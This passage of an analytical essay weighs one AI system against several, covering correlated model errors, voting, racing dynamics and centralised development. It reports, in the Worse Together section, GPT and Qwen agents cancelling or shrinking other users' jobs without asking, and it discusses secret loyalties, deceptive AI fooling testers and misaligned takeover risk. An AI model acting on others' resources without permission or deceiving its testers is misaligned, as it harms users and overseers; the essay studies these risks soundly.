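| System 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System 2 | Yes | No | No |
| System 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

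Each system's verdicts are consistent, but the majority verdicts are not: a majority finds the drug effective, a majority finds it safe, and a majority opposes approving it. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. The ministry would approve the drug if it counted votes on effectiveness and safety, and refuse it if it counted votes on approval.

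List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members that has to judge two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. The group's judgements should be complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its negation, and consistent, so that it never accepts both. They should also be deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. No voting rule can guarantee all this if it meets three further conditions:

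- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- Anonymity: the rule gives no member special weight.
- Systematicity: the rule decides every proposition in the same way, looking only at which members accept it.

The drug example contains the core of the proof. Two systems accept "effective", two accept "safe", and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both effective and safe", because it has rejected "not both". But that implies "effective", which the group has also rejected.

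The theorem may seem to favour a single judge. If the ministry adopts one system's verdicts as its own, it gives up anonymity and its judgements are as consistent as that system's. But List and Pettit describe other ways out, each of which gives up something else:

- The ministry can vote only on whether the drug is effective and safe, and derive the decision from the results. This gives up systematicity.
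- It can accept only propositions with a large enough majority and leave the rest undecided, which gives up completeness. With k propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the three in the example, all three systems would have to agree.
- It can hope that discussion brings the systems' opinions into line along a single scale, from left to right. Majority voting is then always consistent if the number of systems is odd, but the rule no longer covers every combination of opinions.

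A group can also use its single judge only when votes conflict, and let members appeal the decision. The best system would then break deadlocks without replacing the others.

The theorem concerns consistency, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. Suppose each system is right 80% of the time about effectiveness and 80% of the time about safety, with independent errors. A single system is then right about both 64% of the time, while a majority of three is right about each 89.6% of the time and about both 80% of the time. If the ministry takes a majority vote on each ground and derives its decision from the results, its judgements are consistent and more accurate than those of any one system. A single system that was right 90% of the time on each ground would do about as well as the vote, at 81%, and a more accurate one would do better. The theorem therefore adds little to the case for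 a single judge, which depends on how much more accurate the best system is than the others.

Relying on one AI system does not ensure consistency either. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgements are consistent with one another, as a careful human judge's might be. But copies of one system do not always give the same answer. A ministry that asked one copy about effectiveness, another about safety and a third about approval could get the same contradiction as in the table.

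## Whether today's AI systems make independent errors

A ministry that compares several systems, or lets them vote, gains most if they make different mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes the gain from voting when judges answer a yes-or-no question and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 90% on a panel of nine, and 98% on a panel of 25.

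The figure for nine judges is the chance that at least five of them are right. It is the sum of C(9, i) × 0.7ⁱ × 0.3⁹⁻ⁱ for i from 5 to 9, where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of nine. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the judges' errors are independent. If all nine always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

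### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software engineers relied on independence between programs long before anyone could consult several AI systems. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The Airbus A310 had two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much.

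In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

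The shared mistakes tended to be subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Students from both universities shared mistakes, so a common teacher cannot fully explain them. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everybody.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of inaccuracy. The original paper was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It covered one small problem and concluded only that using several versions together may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

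*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors instead of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with those from 1986.

| Authors of the programs | Joint failures expected if independent, per million inputs | Joint failures observed |
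|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students', but the gap between the expected and observed numbers was wider in two of the three languages. Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped, since groups of programs were more reliable on average than single ones. But a group can beat its average member fairly easily, and a buyer may care more about whether it beats its best member.

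### Nine models, about two votes

The coefficient φ (phi) measures how much two judges' errors overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same questions. Two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of questions if their errors were independent. If φ is 0.39, they are both wrong on 17%.

For a panel of k judges with a mean pairwise correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

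n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average varies by chance. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n, and the average of k correlated votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The number of effective votes, n_eff, is the n that makes these two variances equal. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so a panel with φ = 0.39 has at most about 2.6 effective votes, however large it is.

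In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models took three tests of 1,000 items each. In two of them, they read a pair of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. On the first test the mean φ was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

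| Test | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Effective votes, models | Effective votes, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Choice of explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 | 4.03 |

Kohli estimated that a panel of nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have scored about 94% on the first test. The actual panel matched its best member on that test and scored below it on the other two. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, so a user who treated a unanimous answer as almost certainly right would have been overconfident.

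Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising φ to 0.456. Hard questions explain some of the overlap, but even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

The comparison with people is less secure. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten answers to each item from the pool of 100, as if the annotators were interchangeable. This leaves out habits that a particular person brings to many items. People also supplied the answer key, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as the right answer, and all the models that avoided it would be marked wrong on the same item. The human advantage is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

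Voting on sentence pairs is also a narrow task, but models' errors are similarly correlated when they make numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.906. By the same formula, 30 of those are worth only 1.1, so using different models is only slightly better than asking one model repeatedly.

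### Better models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two choices matched 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option almost every time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

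Two models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. If this trend continues, rival systems will become less useful as checks on one another just when people find it hardest to check them.

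Random choice is an easy standard to exceed, because test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and even people who had never met would often choose the same one. The test can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but they show that when models agree on an answer marked wrong, they may be right.

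The measure used by Kim and colleagues also covers only the questions that both models missed. As models improve, there are fewer of these questions, so two models' mistakes can become more alike even as the models fail together less often.

### When every model is wrong

The number of effective votes depends only on how pairs of models err, so it can miss differences in how a whole group errs. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 10. φ is then 0.375 for every pair, which gives 1.7 effective votes. Both figures are the same whether the overlaps fall on the same ten questions for all three pairs or on a different ten for each pair.

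| | Same ten questions | Different ten for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Best possible score from choosing among their answers | 90% | 100% |

A single model scores 80%. A majority vote scores 90% in the first case and 70% in the second, although every statistic about individual models and pairs of models is the same in both.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of questions, where β (beta) is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. This limit applies to voting and to routers, which are programs that send each question to the model that seems most likely to answer it correctly.

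Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to measure β, the share of problems that every model fails. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%, and even choosing the best model for each problem could score no more than 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail together on only about 2% of the problems. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, and all 18 failed the same five.

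When Chen gave models 79 science questions without multiple-choice options, all of them failed on the same ten. Their errors had seemed less alike with the options included, since at least one of 52 models was right on each of the full set of 130 questions. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the difference, because with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will often pick the right answer by chance. A panel of five language models marked the open-ended answers, so shared errors may have affected the marking too.

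Even when some model has the right answer, it is hard to know which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions about Colombian law, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chen tried four routers, which pick a model for each question, on a smaller group of 15 models, and none clearly beat always using the best model. One router, itself a language model, sent every question to the best model.

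Combining models helped when they were about equally good. In one of Chen's tests, three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On the mathematics problems the gain was 2.0 points, too small to rule out chance. When Chen combined models of unequal quality by vote, the group usually did worse than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

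### Choosing a model from a different family

A buyer who wants independent advice appears to gain little by choosing models from different companies. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* finds no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

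Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. They studied 15 open-weight models from five families and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

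The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and only the second depends on correlation. The table applies the formula to a few invented pairs, using correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, which Gorbett and colleagues found with one of their methods.

| Pair of models | False claims that each accepts | φ | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
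| Different families | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different families, second model weaker | 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, both models better | 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Pairing a model with one from a different family instead of its own removes about a sixth of the errors the two share, but most of that gain disappears if the second model is slightly weaker. Halving both models' error rates removes more than half of the shared errors.

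Their measurements fit this pattern. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the other, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families very slightly increased shared errors. Both differences are small compared with the range across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a second model would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on which company made each model.

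The second model still exposed about two fifths of the better model's errors by disagreeing with it. In the ministry's idealised example, where errors were independent, the weaker system exposed four fifths. A real second opinion may therefore expose about half as many errors as the theory predicts, which is still much better than none if errors have serious consequences.

### The same metaphor for time

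For questions with no right answer, the concern is that models will all suggest the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 requests, the average similarity between different models' answers was 71% to 82%, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests mostly score 10% to 20%.

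Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if the ideas differ. They found that such pairs typically score 70% to 72%, close to the similarity that had seemed alarming. Pairs in the original study were still two to three times as likely as these to score above 80%, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected answers from people, which may also resemble one another.

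The count of metaphors is easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and they could increase the variety by changing the prompt. These results suggest that the models can produce other ideas but rarely do by default. This is a problem for someone who consults several models to get different ideas, but it isn't a shared error, because a river is a good metaphor for time.

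### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Shared errors can do harm even if everyone uses the most accurate system available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for firms that choose from the same pool of job applicants. Monoculture here means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm.

In a simple invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, and a coin toss decides which firm goes first. One applicant is excellent and the other two are ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm is more accurate, with rates of 70%, 15% and 15%. The recruiters make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

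If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on its list, who include the excellent applicant 85% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the excellent applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently picks the excellent applicant over the remaining ordinary one 70% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant is therefore 60% + 40% × 70%, or 88%.

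The firms would nevertheless both choose the algorithm. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm improves its own chance of hiring the excellent applicant by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both use recruiters. Their combined chance is highest, at 91%, when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, but neither firm wants to be the one with the recruiter.

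Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which this happens. The algorithm must be better than the recruiters, but only moderately, because everyone should use an algorithm that is nearly perfect. The loss can be tiny. In one example with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another with two firms the loss is about 4%. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, there is no loss at all. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that, in a broad class of such models, firms acting in their own interest always get at least half of the best possible total value. They find this reassuring, though a loss of half would be large if it ever occurred.

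The result depends on the firms competing for the same few people. Two hospitals diagnosing different patients don't compete in this way, so if both use the more accurate system, they make more correct diagnoses on average. Research is closer to the hiring model, because a second laboratory adds little by pursuing the same idea as the first.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect on hiring with actual language models and CVs. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good models should all rank unsuitable applicants low. But a suitable applicant whom one firm's model underrates cannot count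 on another firm's model to rank them higher.

### Deeper diversity or outside checks

People who favour a single centralised system can fairly say that a panel of today's models is a poor substitute for the best one. In Kohli's tests, one model did as well as a panel of nine, or better. Money for the extra models might be better spent on other kinds of checks, such as laboratory tests, proof checkers or human experts.

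This argument assumes that the buyer knows which model is best, but Kohli needed the answer key to find out. The best model also changed between tests, from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the first set of sentence pairs to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. On the first set, the average panel member scored 67.5% and the majority vote scored 72.0%, so a buyer who didn't know which model to trust would have done better, on average, by using the vote than by picking one model at random.

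Outside checks also have to be independent of the models they check. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, it overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that needs no answer key. The checker asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. If both answer yes only to the second, they also share an error, but the check misses it because their answers are consistent.

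People who favour pluralism can reply that these studies compared products of nearly the same kind. The studies give reason not to assume that models from different vendors judge independently, but they provide little evidence about systems from a different research programme. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation to about 0.20 would give a nine-member panel 3.5 effective votes. It is still unknown whether models with different designs, or panels that mix people and models, could achieve this.

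Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to be cautious about assuming that different systems make independent errors. Their students had studied subjects from astronomy to management science, and still made mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways all their components could fail at once and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. A developer building a second AI system for its independence could likewise choose data and methods that cover the first system's known failures.

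## One development project or several: racing, security and power

One organisation could build both of those systems, so the case for independent designs does not settle how many organisations should control the strongest AI. If the leading Western developers merged, they would stop racing one another, and one group would decide when a system was safe to release. That group would also hold far more power than any AI company does now.

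### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

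In the simplest case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains se × ε/μ. In return it accepts a chance of disaster that is higher by ε, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. The gain and the cost balance at

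s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is more likely to lose anyway, and a loser's precautions make no difference.

If the teams know each other's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. It can then choose a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to drop to a safety level of 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. The leader could take every precaution if its lead were 0.5, but takes almost none when its lead is close to zero.

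The table gives the risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so at μ = 5, skill usually decides the race and the risks are lower. The race is never safer when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. More teams usually add risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

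Today's developers see one another's scores on public tests, so their situation is closest to the bottom row, at least for released models. Their leads are also narrow, so a developer that takes more care could easily lose its lead. But the race model has only one prize, whereas a company that comes a close second can still make money, so it has less reason to take risks.

In this model, a single team would win whatever it did, so it would take every precaution and its risk of disaster would be zero. That result follows from the assumption that only teams that cut corners have disasters, but a careful monopoly could still make an honest mistake. Teams could also slow a race without merging. With five ignorant teams and μ = 1, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the risk from 60% to zero, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

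People inside the companies seem to feel the pressure. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter in 2026 that 1,337 employees, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Such a request makes sense if each company believes it would fall behind by slowing down alone.

### Ten projects and one bad judgement

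Several projects can be dangerous even if none of them is racing and all of them want what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. If the action is harmful and each of N members has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

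1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose that ten AI projects could each release the same dangerous model, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single project.

One historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

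The curse is Condorcet's jury theorem in reverse, because when anyone can release a system, the outcome depends on the group's most optimistic judgement rather than the typical one that a vote would follow. The ten projects could therefore reduce the risk without merging, by agreeing to release a system only when most of them thought it safe. The chance of a wrong release would then fall to about three in a million, compared with 5% for a single project. That figure assumes independent errors, which present AI systems do not make. If all ten projects trusted the same flawed test, they would all go wrong together 5% of the time, and neither the number of projects nor a vote would change the risk.

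The voting rule also has to allow good releases. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto, like unilateral action, lets one project's mistake decide the outcome, but the mistake blocks a good release instead of causing a bad one. If a safe and useful system needed the consent of all ten projects, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 40% of the time. They compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

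*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the unilateralist's curse depends on people acting on their own first impression. A more careful project would reason that its decision matters only if every other project has held back, in which case the others have probably seen a reason for caution. But if all of them reasoned this way, none would act, and their inaction would carry no information. The solution is for each project with a favourable first impression to act only some of the time.

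Careful reasoning by separate projects can greatly reduce the risk of a harmful release, but an agreement between them works much better. If 15 projects each have the right impression of a system 75% of the time and simply follow it, at least one releases a harmful system 99% of the time. If each project with a good impression acts about 15% of the time, as the post's formula recommends, this falls to 43%, but the projects also fail to release a good system 18% of the time. A majority vote makes the wrong choice less than 2% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. The claim in its title holds for many inventions, since one optimist is enough to get a good idea tried, but this is much weaker support for acting alone when a mistake cannot be undone.

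### When separate agents do worse than one

Experiments with AI agents give some direct evidence on how one decision-maker compares with several. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents handled tasks for several users who shared a limited resource. In one version, a single coordinator served every user. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

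A coordinator did better than separate agents in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, many agents stopped taking part. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, though this tended to raise the team's score.

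In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as for only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had committed before it saw the message.

Simple fixes removed most of these gaps and sometimes reversed them. In the clinic, where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, a team of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The team's success rate rose to 95.3% after Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The software team improved from 81% to 97%, above the coordinator's 92%, when it had an agreed order of priority and a lead who dropped the last item. On the computing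 budget, teams whose lead ranked jobs by value also beat the coordinator, but only in teams of four and eight.

These results apply only partly to development projects. They concern running copies that serve different users, and one company could own all the copies. The coordinator had no interests of its own and could not keep the computing budget for itself. Nobody had to worry about who controlled it, whereas that worry is the main objection to a single AI project. The most applicable lesson is that separate parties waste a shared resource when nobody is responsible for setting priorities. The fixes suggest that shared rules can prevent much of this waste without a merger, provided somebody is able to impose them.

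### What a merger would concentrate

In a Forethought note on a single Western project, the researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three ways a merger would concentrate power.

First, merging the projects would remove competitors. The merged project would have more money, chips and staff than any one of its predecessors. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, which would make an AI system serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. Rival developers are among the few people who could detect such loyalties.

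Second, people outside the project would have worse access to advanced AI. A company that faces competition has to sell its best systems or lose customers, while a monopoly can keep those systems for itself. The more AI can do, the more power everyone else would lose by not having access to it.

Third, the project would become more closely tied to the US government. Any leading developer will probably work with the government, but five companies would have to share the president's attention. A single project could use the state's resources more fully, and the project and the government would each become less able to restrain the other.

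A government could write safeguards into the project's charter, such as a duty to share its models with private sellers or a ban on lobbying politicians. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would constrain the project less than competition would, because companies that ignore their rivals go out of business, but a monopoly can ignore its charter unless someone is still strong enough to enforce it. They have seen no design that solves this problem.

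Another objection to concentrated power holds even if the project behaves well. People who depend on the goodwill of one organisation lack a kind of freedom, as the subjects of a benevolent dictator do. Having several projects protects against this only as long as they do not collude.

### Weaker gains than they first appear

The gains that might justify this concentration are uncertain. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but teams inside the project could still compete for chips and credit. Regulation could slow the race without a merger. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and some customers prefer a safer product.

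The effect of a single US project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A large state project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it awkward to pause it while it was ahead.

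*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for government involvement on security grounds. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and special forces operators. It cites the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets most of what its developer spent billions to create, and one project has fewer systems to defend than five.

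If each of five projects independently had a 10% chance of such a theft, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would lose its model. A single merged project with the same 10% risk would be much safer, but it would be a more valuable target, and the benefit would disappear if stronger attacks raised its risk above 41%. Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would protect better against criminals and small states than against China, which has the means to steal a model and would have an even stronger motive. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not help several companies defend themselves, but admit that they are not security experts.

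In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. One difference is that the Manhattan Project had no private customers, while the AI companies have more than a billion users between them.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude against a merger and list several ways they could be wrong. The most important may be their estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They put it below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Suppose that a merger removed a fifth of that risk but added four percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10% would reject the merger, because it removes two points of risk and adds four, while someone who puts it at 50% would accept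 it, because it removes ten. Different estimates of the chance of takeover probably explain much of the disagreement about centralisation.

They also consider the objection that the question doesn't matter because market forces will produce a single project anyway. Rising training costs do favour fewer developers, but two companies can split the market and both profit if sales bring in more than twice the cost of training a leading model. Governments could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model.

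### The case for a world of several strong systems

The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* goes further in arguing for several projects rather than one. It comes from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised AI, and responds to forecasts in which a single AI or state project becomes dominant. It argues that large institutions drift from their purpose and become hostile to new ideas, and that an organisation with ultimate power attracts ruthless people who want to run it. It also argues that rival states might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons, if they believed one project was about to take control of the world.

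A single project is also a single point of failure. A deceptive AI system would have to fool only one group of testers, and the public often finds faults in released models that their developers missed. But a single project could reduce this weakness by dividing itself into parts. The post's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each part of a computer access only to what it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one part cannot reach the rest.

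The post concedes several objections. Advanced AI could enable many groups to build biological weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Some projects might keep trying to take over. Others might get stuck in a situation that they all dislike but none can escape on its own, as in the race model. And if democracies give up their present lead, a dictatorship might take advantage. The post offers AI tools for negotiation and verification as a partial answer, but most of these tools are at an early stage. It also points out that concentrated power has often led to atrocities. This history is good evidence about states, but the world has never had a single government, and its rival powers have fought terrible wars.

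A comment below the post clarifies the central disagreement by pointing out that several advanced systems are more likely than one to include a well-aligned system, but also more likely to include a badly aligned one. Suppose that each system has an independent 80% chance of being safe. With five systems instead of one, the chance that all are dangerous falls from 20% to 0.03%, but the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from 20% to 67%. Several systems are therefore better if the good ones can restrain the bad, and worse if one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

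One commenter expects that people could affect the outcome of a conflict between AI systems by siding with one against another, even if they could control neither on their own. This seems plausible for a contest over money or influence, but much less so for an attack with an engineered virus, which is easier to release than to stop. Shared training methods also weaken the argument, because systems built in the same way could all be unsafe for the same reason.

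### How the first project could become a world government

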